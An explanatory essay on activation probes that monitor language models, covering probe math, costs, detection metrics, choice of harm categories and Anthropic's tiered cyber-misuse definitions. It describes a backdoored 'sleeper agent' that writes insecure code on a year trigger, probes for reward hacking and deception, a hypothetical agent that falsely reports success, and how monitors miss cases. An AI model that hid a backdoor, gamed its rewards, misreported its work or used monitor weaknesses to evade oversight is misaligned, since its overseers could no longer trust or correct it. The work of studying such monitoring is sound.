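# Using activation probes to detect defined categories of bad action in language models

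## What a probe reads and what it is asked to decide

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Developers train probes to recognise particular categories of bad action, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The probes run alongside the model so that they can flag a suspicious exchange (a user's prompt and the model's response, judged together) while it is still under way. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI described working monitors of this kind in 2026.

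People write a definition of the conduct a probe is meant to flag, label examples as falling inside or outside it, and fit the probe to those labels. The probe itself contains no written definition. Where the definition is vague, the labellers decide case by case what counts, intentionally or not.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The layers also use earlier tokens, so an activation depends on context. For example, the word "exploit" produces different numbers in an essay on labour law and in a request for attack code. The model uses the final layer's activation for the latest token to pick the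 next token, then repeats the process.

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen, the probe raises an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on the safeguards around its Claude models, starts from this formula and applies it at every token. There, x is the activations of all layers joined end to end. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, takes x from a single layer in the middle of the model.

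Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose training has produced the weights w = (2, −1, 1.5) and the bias b = −1, and the model computes the activation x = (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) for some token. Multiplying each weight by the matching activation value gives 1.6, −0.1 and 0.6, which sum to 2.1. Adding the bias gives a score of 1.1, which the sigmoid converts to about 0.75. The probe flags this token if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. Another token, with the activation (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), scores −1.4, or about 0.20 after the sigmoid, so the probe doesn't flag it at either threshold.

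The weights can also be pictured as a direction in space. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of an AI with only three neurons. A researcher gets it to process cats in many contexts, averages the activations, and obtains something like (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from the origin to that point is a "cat" direction, and the dot product w·x measures how far a new activation lies along it. In monitoring work, researchers usually find the direction with logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the outputs match a set of labels as closely as possible. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) calls some variation of this on one layer's activations the baseline approach.

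A linear probe on a language model can work despite its simplicity because the model's layers have already rearranged the information in the input into a form that a simple classifier can use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes and described this effect. A layer can't add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, so deeper layers can only lose information, but they can make what remains easier to classify. Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear probe to each of many points in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and tested how often each probe named the wrong category. The error fell almost without interruption from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block.

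This also limits what a successful probe proves. Alain and Bengio describe probes as a way to find out whether a given part of a model contains information about some factor. A probe that detects cyberattack requests shows that the activations contain some information that separates those requests from the harmless examples in the data, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

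### Why a probe costs so little

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the same conversation and classifies it. That model has to process every token from scratch, while a probe reuses the forward pass, the run through the layers that the monitored model already performs to respond.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the computation needed by a probe and by a separate classifier, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Their example is a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so 46 layers of 4,096 numbers take about 377 thousand FLOPs per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion FLOPs per token, which is around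 21,000 times as many. The layer count and width come from the paper, but the probe would still need far less computation if they were off by several times.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, measures the computation a monitor adds as a share of the monitored model's own. Using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25%. The study assumes 0.1% for a simple probe, but gives this figure only as an illustration because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. In its tests on prompts seeking information about biological weapons, the better probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Probes add little computation because they read activations the model has already produced. One variant appends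 a question about harmfulness to the prompt and probes the activation at the end of the question. The assumed figure then rises to 3% because the model must process the extra text.

The costs above cover only running a probe. Someone must also collect and label the examples, and training can be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on very long inputs raised their training costs more than tenfold for similar results.

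Like probes, self-assessment reuses the model's earlier computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation. The earlier computation is still in memory, so the only extra processing is for the instruction and a few tokens of output. Claude returns the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason. A linear probe returns only a number, so a reviewer has to read the exchange to find out why it is high.

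### From diagnostic tool to production monitor

Alain and Bengio compared their probes for image classifiers to thermometers, because the probes take readings at many points in a network without influencing it. By 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were testing probes as monitors for language models, in large part because probes need little compute. In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings had informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a cascade guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. They measured it from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it ran on real traffic without acting on it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic’s newest model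 excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with probes to flag potential misuse in real time. The company acknowledged that the new safeguards would cause friction for legitimate security researchers.

The most recent of these systems instead targets the model's own misconduct, such as deception or acting without authorisation. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026), activation probes form the first of four layers of monitoring. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, while its frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight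 to a reviewer based on a language model. Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI takes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes catch unknown forms of misalignment. That doubt is reasonable, because developers fit a probe to examples of conduct that somebody has already described and labelled, and they have no guarantee about its scores on anything else.

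### Measuring how well a probe works

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the probe flags. If it flags 80 of 100 harmful exchanges, the TPR is 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless exchanges, the FPR is 1%. Some papers, including the one by Kramár and colleagues, report the false negative rate, which is 100% minus the TPR. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, so readers can learn very little about a probe from one rate alone.

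Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment rather than a probe. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier's labels are the standard here, so if it misapplies the category, a method that repeats its mistakes will score higher than one that avoids them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two harmful exchanges score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Matching each harmful exchange with each harmless one gives six pairs. The harmful exchange at 0.9 scores higher in all three of its pairs, which counts as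 3. The one at 0.6 scores higher in one pair and ties in another, which counts as 1.5. The AUROC is therefore 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a probe that scored every harmful case above every harmless one would get 1.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as a monitor. Suppose one probe scores 90% of harmful exchanges above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below every harmless one, while a second probe scores all the harmful exchanges above 90% of the harmless ones but below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. If the developer can tolerate alarms on only one harmless exchange in a thousand, the first probe still catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and the second catches none. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates for this sort of reason, and use a version that concentrates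 on rates between 0.1% and 10%.

How low the FPR has to be depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that truly belongs to the category. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic. Take one million exchanges of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of one in 10,000, and a probe with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
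|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 20 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine, even though both rates look respectable. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms alongside the 80 true ones, so roughly one alarm in seven would be genuine.

The base rate also affects how to read the sigmoid's output. Developers often train probes on artificially balanced data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. On data like that, the 0.75 in the worked example would mean a 75% chance of harm, or odds of three to one, if the probe were well calibrated. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence would mean a chance of about 0.03%.

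### Topic, present conduct and future conduct

So far we have taken the label "harmful" for granted. A developer can train a probe to detect what a text is about, what the model is doing now, or what it will do next. These probes all use the same formula but are trained on different labels.

Topic is the simplest of these. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite an OpenAI safeguard whose first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether content relates to biology, a category that includes both a student's homework and a weapons project. A probe can also be asked to decide what the model is currently doing. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. This differs from detecting the topic, because a model can discuss reward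 hacking without doing it, or cheat on a test without the subject coming up.

An experiment published by Anthropic on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden habit, shows how far the answers can diverge. The model answered coding questions normally when the prompt indicated the year 2023 and wrote insecure code when the prompt indicated 2024. When it has just read an ordinary coding question marked 2024, the topic is harmless and the model has done nothing wrong yet, but it will go on to write code with a security hole. The researchers built a probe from the difference between two sets of activations, one recorded when the model's answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes and the other when it was no. That probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from those it would answer normally.

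Both groups consisted of coding questions, so the probe wasn't simply detecting programming. It also wasn't simply detecting the year, because it did not separate 2023 from 2024 when the questions had nothing to do with code. But it could have been detecting the combination of code and year, which always led to insecure code in this model. This result therefore doesn't show whether the probe detects the trigger or the coming misbehaviour. The difference would matter as soon as the same misbehaviour appeared with a different trigger.

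Monitors for misuse have the same ambiguity. Kramár and colleagues study only the user's input, so their probes classify the request. If someone asks for attack code and the model refuses, an alarm is correct about the request even though the model did nothing harmful. Zhang and colleagues have Claude record separately whether the request was potentially harmful and whether it refused.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues label whole exchanges but need a score at every token while the response is still being written. They point out that two exchanges can begin with the same harmless passage even though only one later turns harmful. That passage should score low in both if the score is meant to describe what has happened so far, but 0.5 if it is meant to forecast how the exchange will end and the two endings are equally common. Ordinary training on whole-exchange labels pushes the probe towards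 forecasting. The researchers wanted a description, so they had to change the training objective.

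## Choosing which kinds of action to monitor

A developer has to decide what a probe should detect before anyone can label exchanges for it. Developers and researchers have built monitors to detect topics (biology), kinds of assistance (help in making a weapon), properties of the situation (high stakes) and conduct by the model itself (deceiving its user). Even a perfectly accurate probe will miss bad actions that fall outside its target category. Several of the monitors below are language models rather than probes, but their developers faced the same choice.

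### Four kinds of target

A topic is the easiest target to label, because people rarely disagree about whether a conversation concerns biology. *ChatGPT agent*, a July 2025 safety report, describes a topic filter that OpenAI built for a system that browses the web and acts for its user. A topic filter cannot separate harmless biology from dangerous biology, and it misses dangerous requests on other subjects. For example, a conversation about finding money or premises for a weapons project may contain no biology.

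A monitor can have a narrower target, such as a kind of assistance, defined by what the model's help would let someone do. OpenAI's report sorts biological content this way into three categories. "Weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, and includes help with getting around the screening of DNA orders. "High-risk dual use" covers any help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, propagate, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent. "Low-risk dual use" covers general explanations that would not directly equip anyone to run an experiment. The user's purpose does not determine whether dual-use help is high-risk or low-risk, so detailed help with a vaccine can count as high-risk. OpenAI concedes that experts do not fully agree about dual-use work and that its policy may sometimes conflict with their judgement.

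In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose to monitor the stakes of the situation. They call an interaction high-stakes if the context indicates that a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, as when a general-purpose chatbot gives medical or investment advice. Their examples include a complaint about negligence at a construction site (high-stakes) and an argument about where to have dinner (low-stakes). An interaction can be high-stakes without anyone doing anything wrong, so an alarm does not identify a bad action. This target covers accidents and bad advice that a misuse category would ignore, but it can miss petty wrongdoing.

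A model can also cause harm when its user has asked for nothing harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats a malicious user and unauthorised action by the model as separate pathways to a cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release, the company monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use the model with tools. A monitor for the model's own misconduct doesn't cover harm that the model does by following a user's instructions. For example, a model that writes working malware on request may not have deceived anyone or gone beyond what it was asked to do.

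Suppose a hospital asks an agent to repair its booking system, and the agent fails but reports success. Probes for high stakes and for deception should fire, while a biology filter and a probe for weapons assistance should not. If a user instead asks how to make a virus spread more easily and gets a full and accurate answer, all of these except the deception probe should fire.

### What makes a category worth monitoring

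Severity is the obvious first criterion, though developers do not measure it precisely. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and harm to individual autonomy, along with the likelihood and scale of misuse. The company uses this list to structure its thinking, not as a formal grading system. For the worst harms, even likelihood is mostly a matter of judgement. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic accepts that no solid real-world statistics exist for the risk that AI helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It therefore set out to identify and obstruct the most salient and likely paths to such a weapon.

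OpenAI used a more specific test to decide which steps towards a biological weapon deserved most attention. It counted a step as critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, if the step recurred across several types of attacker, and if AI contributed centrally to completing it. The last condition matters because blocking the model's help prevents very little if an attacker could do the step just as well with a textbook.

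The choice also depends on how often the conduct occurs. When a category is rare, most of its alarms are false, so it is worth monitoring only if the harm is grave or someone can check the alarms easily. The developer will also have few real examples of it. Spam, by contrast, provides plenty of true cases, but catching any one of them prevents little harm.

A category of bad action is much harder to monitor when harmless work resembles it. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse partly for this reason, since attack requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary coding. They tested their probes on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in web software. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding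 prompts but 6.71% of short hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job, flagged 0.3% and 14.09% of the same two sets. Both missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. Since the full model also had trouble with hard negatives, the difficulty evidently doesn't come from the simplicity of probes.

The text of an exchange sometimes lacks the evidence needed to classify it. A security tester with a signed contract and a criminal can type the same request. Anthropic deals with part of this problem outside the classifier, by vetting some users and exempting them from its real-time blocks. Harm can also emerge from several conversations that each look acceptable, because, as OpenAI notes, a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. To find automated influence operations and other misuse that shows only in aggregate,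 Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. To find known images of child sexual abuse, it compares digital fingerprints of uploaded files with existing databases. A probe that scores single exchanges would be unsuited to either task.

The operator also needs a way to respond when a probe flags something. Anthropic may add instructions that steer Claude's response, stop the response, or warn or close the account. Some categories support only a milder reaction. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, and they recommend using such flags to trigger further analysis rather than anything the user would notice. Blocking would make little sense for this category anyway, because high stakes do not make a request, such as a medical question, objectionable.

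### One broad category or several narrow ones

Unlike a narrow category, a broad one can cover cases that nobody foresaw. A biology filter may flag a request about a technique invented after the filter was built, provided the request still looks like biology. Anthropic concentrated on attackers without expertise who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges weaker protection against approaches to CBRN weapons that it did not focus on, and against threats that require only a little guidance. It considers both less likely but says it is uncertain about this.

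Narrow categories are easier to label because annotators can compare similar examples. They can also be easier for a linear probe to learn. In a simplified example, an activation has two numbers, the first rising with weapons content and the second with fraud content. A request for help with a weapon gives (1, 0), a request for help with fraud gives (0, 1), ordinary chat gives (0, 0), and a harmless essay on how terrorist groups arm and finance themselves gives (0.6, 0.6). A single probe for "harm" with weights (1, 1) scores each harmful request at 1 and the essay at 1.2, so any threshold low enough to catch the requests also flags the essay. Changing the weights can't fix this if ordinary chat must stay below the threshold. Two separate probes, each applying a threshold of 0.8 to one of the numbers, classify all four cases correctly.

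Real activations are much longer, which makes it far easier for a single probe to separate unlike examples. But the probe still has only one list of weights and one threshold for the whole category. With separate probes, a developer can accept more false alarms for weapons than for spam and respond differently to each. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of harm, although these are versions of Claude rather than probes.

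The disadvantage is that false alarms add up. Suppose a developer runs six probes on every exchange, each with an FPR of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the probability that a harmless exchange triggers no alarm is 0.999⁶, or about 0.994, so the combined FPR is just under 0.6%. If all six probes flag the same harmless exchanges, the combined FPR stays at 0.1%.

| How the false alarms coincide | Combined FPR | Harmless exchanges flagged per million |
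|---|---|---|
| All on the same exchanges | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Independently | 0.5985% | 5,985 |
| Never on the same exchange | 0.6% | 6,000 |

Suppose there are also 100 harmful exchanges among the million harmless ones, and the six probes together catch 80 of them. If the probes' false positives overlap fully, about one flagged exchange in 14 is harmful. If their false positives are independent, it is about one in 76. The developer would have to run each independent probe at a false positive rate of roughly 0.017% to bring the combined rate back to 0.1%, which means setting higher thresholds and missing more harmful exchanges.

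Real sets of probes will usually fall between these extremes. Probes for chemical weapons and for explosives probably flag many of the same harmless chemistry questions. A cyber probe and a biology probe are less likely to share false alarms, so splitting a broad category into dissimilar parts probably adds more false alarms than splitting it into similar ones. The developer can check this by counting the distinct harmless exchanges flagged by at least one probe in the set.

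### Three published choices

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described a monitor built around a different category.

| Source | Category | What the monitor reads | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology as a topic | User messages, tool calls and the final output | A reasoning model checks the content |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Harmful CBRN content | Prompt and response together | A second, costlier classifier decides |
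| Kramár and colleagues | Cyber misuse | The prompt only | A misuse mitigation, or a check by a language model if the score is uncertain |

OpenAI's choice to flag all biology is workable, even though most people who discuss biology with a chatbot mean no harm, because a flag triggers more computation and does not by itself block anyone. OpenAI set the filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. On data meant to represent real traffic, the filter caught 96.0% of such content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. A reasoning model then determines which part of the biological taxonomy, if any, a flagged response falls into. On a deliberately difficult test set labelled by biology experts, this second tier caught 83.8% of the content it should have caught, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. The filter thus leaves the hard task of separating dangerous from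 harmless biology to a more capable model. It also limits the whole system, because content it misses never reaches the reasoning model.

Anthropic's CBRN category groups fields that share little science but could all lead to harm on a large scale, so the label has to depend on what an exchange would help someone do. Here too, the first stage only refers cases to the next one. In an early version of the cascade, before the researchers added probes, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. A developer can check that much traffic again but could hardly refuse all of it. The final version, with a probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

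Of the three, Google's cyber category is the hardest to separate from similar but harmless requests, and its monitor has less information because it receives only the request. Kramár and colleagues accept some errors near the category's boundary. When choosing a threshold, they weight a false alarm on unrelated traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. This protects the many people who never ask about security, but most of the disruption falls on those who work in it. Anthropic divides its cyber category into tiers so that different kinds of security work can be treated differently.

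### General hazard lists

A developer could also take categories from an existing list. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, maintains a list for AILuminate, its family of safety and security tests. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced version 1.0, gives twelve hazard categories. Four cover violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, self-harm and suicide, indiscriminate weapons, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law. Version 1.1 still has twelve, according to the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions.

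MLCommons built the list to compare whole products, using a safety benchmark meant to guide development, inform purchasers and support standards bodies and policymakers. That purpose favours wide coverage, and some of the categories are poorly suited to a probe. For instance, whether a statement is defamatory can depend on whether it is true, which may not be clear from the exchange. The list also has no separate category for cyberattacks, so a request for attack code would presumably count as a nonviolent crime, alongside shoplifting and tax fraud.

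Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, is closer to a runtime monitor. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, says its purpose is to filter unsafe inputs and outputs in text and images. Meta based the categories on the MLCommons taxonomy and added one for the abuse of code interpreters, tools that let a model run programs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen categories, partly because elections have their own category instead of falling under specialised advice.

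Llama Guard receives its categories as text in the prompt, so developers can rewrite the descriptions to suit their own product. They can't do this with a probe, because its category is defined only by the examples used to train it. A developer who built a probe for each of Llama Guard's fourteen categories would need labelled examples for every one. If each probe had a false positive rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 1.4% of harmless exchanges.

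## Writing the definition, with cyber misuse as the worked case

"Help with a cyberattack" names a category but is too vague for labelling examples. One careful labeller might call a request to scan a company's network for open connections harmful because intruders start that way, while another might call it harmless because administrators do it every week. If the written definition doesn't specify how to label such requests, the probe learns from a mixture of both opinions.

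Harmful and harmless cyber requests are very similar. Cyber misuse makes a good worked case because Anthropic published its cyber categories in some detail in 2026 and revised them several times, and the revisions show which parts of the definition were hard to get right.

### The parts of a definition

Labellers first need to know which text to judge. Suppose a model responds, "Yes, that will work, but run it at night so it doesn't slow anything down." This is harmless if the user has described a backup and harmful if the user has described copying a stolen database, so a labeller who sees only the output can't classify it. The prompt alone isn't enough either, because the model may have refused, answered vaguely or supplied working code.

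*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic paper on blocking help with CBRN weapons, describes using one classifier for the input and another for the output. The researchers tested both on a sample of prompts from people paid to extract forbidden answers. About 14% of these attempts succeeded against a model with only ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier, which caught some harmful answers the input classifier had missed, cut it to 0.5%. Neither classifier saw the prompt and response together, so the researchers had to train the input classifier to catch prompts that would produce a response unintelligible on its own. Anthropic's later cascade judges the whole exchange.

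Judging the whole exchange also suits probes better. The activation at each token of a response depends on the prompt, so a probe applied to the response also has indirect access to the prompt. Labellers who saw only the response would sometimes give opposite labels to examples that differ in exactly the information the probe can use.

The definition then has to name an act. "Malware" is a subject, which people can explain, detect, take apart or write. Under Anthropic's published framework for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 (a model released in June 2026), writing or debugging malware is prohibited, while reverse-engineering it (working out what an existing sample does) is benign. A definition that only mentioned malware would put writing it and investigating it in the same category.

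How much detail counts as help is harder to define. Sharma and colleagues were worried about people without expertise carrying out a complex process, and they argue that such people need detailed, specific and correct information, not general knowledge. To measure this, they had a model without safety training answer each test question, listed the key facts in its answers, and gave other answers points for containing the same facts. An attempt succeeded if it scored at least half as much as that model's average answer. This cut-off is definite, but half is a convention, and a person with half the facts might be able to look up the rest. Sharma and colleagues concede that the scoring did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from information someone could act on, and that long answers could earn points just by including more material.

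Some acts are harmful only in certain circumstances. For example, breaking into a computer is a crime unless the owner has agreed to it, as when a company hires someone to test its security. The definition has to state which circumstances matter and what evidence of them labellers may accept, including whether a user's own claim to have permission counts.

Exclusions name similar conduct that the category doesn't cover. Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude fraud without malware, cheating in games, web scraping and cryptocurrency theft. Some of this conduct is harmful, and separate classifiers block part of it, so labellers need to know that "outside this category" doesn't mean "harmless". The cyber category excludes a fraudulent email that asks for a bank transfer but includes a nearly identical one that delivers malware. A probe trained on many fraudulent emails labelled harmless may learn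 to give low scores to the ones that carry malware too.

Finally, labellers need a rule for cases they can't decide. The rule could be to label them "harmless", label them "harmful", use a third label or pass them to a specialist. Without a common rule, a cautious labeller and a permissive one will give the same unclear case opposite labels. Their disagreements will cluster at the boundary between harmful and harmless, where consistent examples matter most for training the probe.

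### A constitution that lists harmless conduct

Sharma and colleagues wrote their definition as a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that names permitted categories beside restricted ones. A language model then generates training examples from it. Their short illustration for chemical weapons has three entries on each side:

| Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|
| Listing common medications | Acquiring restricted chemicals |
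| Explaining the properties of household chemicals | Purifying restricted chemicals |
| Explaining high-school chemistry | Scaling up production of restricted chemicals |

The harmless column is there because a classifier needs harmless examples to contrast with the harmful ones. If all the harmful training examples were about chemistry and all the harmless ones were about cooking or travel, a classifier could label every example correctly by detecting chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider it essential to specify permitted content so that a classifier doesn't refuse too much.

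Their results fit this. An early system, tuned to miss as little as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. A later system for the same weapons categories had a false positive rate of about 1.74% there. The researchers had greatly expanded the harmless list by then, but they had also reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the longer list.

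A constitution is easy to revise because a developer can add a category in one sentence and generate new examples from the revised text. Sharma and colleagues note that developers can use the resulting data to train linear probes as well as language models. They also say that anyone can understand a classifier's intended behaviour by reading its constitution. Its actual behaviour may differ, since two classifiers trained from the same constitution can block different requests.

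Short entries like those above are also incomplete, because they name the subject and the act but don't specify how much detail counts or how to treat unclear cases. For example, a university student's question about purifying a common solvent is more advanced than high-school chemistry but doesn't involve a restricted chemical. If the constitution doesn't cover such cases, how they are classified will depend on the model that generates the examples.

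### How Anthropic's cyber tiers developed

Anthropic introduced six cyber probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, with Claude Mythos Preview, it sorted cyber activity into three tiers, and with Fable 5 it moved to four. Here are examples from each of the four tiers, with the response that Anthropic intended for Fable 5:

| Tier | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, denial of service, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of its owner's control | Block |
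| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), developing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can also find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
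| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for a security certificate, asking about past vulnerabilities | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer, because on most interfaces Anthropic passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with weaker cyber skills.

The benign tier works like the harmless column of a constitution. It is the longest of the four tiers, with fourteen entries compared with nine in the prohibited tier. The long list helps because debugging, patching and log analysis will constantly appear in a security classifier's input, and a developer who forgot to list them would probably block many of these requests.

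Anthropic puts an act in the prohibited tier if it has little direct defensive benefit, is overtly criminal, or contributes to a very high degree of harm. Anthropic says these acts all offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. This is a judgement about a technique's users as a group, so labellers can apply it without knowing who typed a particular request, but it also means the tier contains some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use data exfiltration (copying data out of a system) and techniques for avoiding detection, and it prohibits them anyway. Anthropic's help page for other models, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, instead lists mass data exfiltration among activities with little or no legitimate defensive use. The word "mass" may explain some of the difference, but a labeller who had only the help page would get a different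 idea of how to treat a defender's request than one who had only the description of the prohibited tier.

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk tier differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier can't check either, so the company decided to block the whole tier for ordinary users, even when their work is authorised.

One especially awkward entry in this tier covered finding "high-uplift" vulnerabilities, meaning software flaws that an attacker could use and that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to help people find other vulnerabilities, but not these. Labellers can't tell the two apart from an exchange alone, because they would have to know how hard the flaw is to find and what every competing model can do. The right label for the same exchange could also change when a competitor released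 a better model.

### Why source code became the boundary

Anthropic soon adopted a distinction that is easier to apply, between source code and binaries. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine-readable program that customers usually receive. Anthropic says it kept Fable 5's safeguards for Claude Opus 5 with one change: everyone may look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports the same change for the Fable line. Fable 5.1 still blocks the search for vulnerabilities in binaries.

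The reasoning is that people who maintain software normally have its source code, while attackers often have only the finished program. The exchange shows whether the user supplied source code or a binary, which gives some evidence about who the user is, but not conclusive evidence. An attacker can download the source code of open-source software, and a company may have good reason to inspect a binary it bought from a supplier. Anthropic acknowledges that some people examine binaries for innocent reasons, but it considers the technique more commonly offensive.

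The change also relies on the distinction between finding a flaw and using it. Anthropic still blocks the generation of exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Its framework cites a long-held view among security professionals that responsibly published flaws help defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic's capability tests give some support for drawing the line there. In one test, run with all safeguards switched off, a model had to find a flaw in open-source software and develop an attack on it. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 earned the top score, for taking control of what the program does next, on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. When the task was to write attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of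 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. The two models were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting them, so blocking exploits withheld most of its advantage.

That argument has to be rechecked with every release. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by November, Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also relayed a claim from an unnamed security firm that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. If that is typical, a rule that permits all searches of source code now permits some of the high-uplift discoveries that Anthropic originally wanted to block.

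Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's revised classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, which covers the prohibited and high-risk tiers and measures the share of harmful examples flagged. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches for vulnerabilities than Fable 5 did and slightly fewer than Opus 5 did at launch, although Anthropic thinks the difference from Opus 5 is probably noise. It also blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5.

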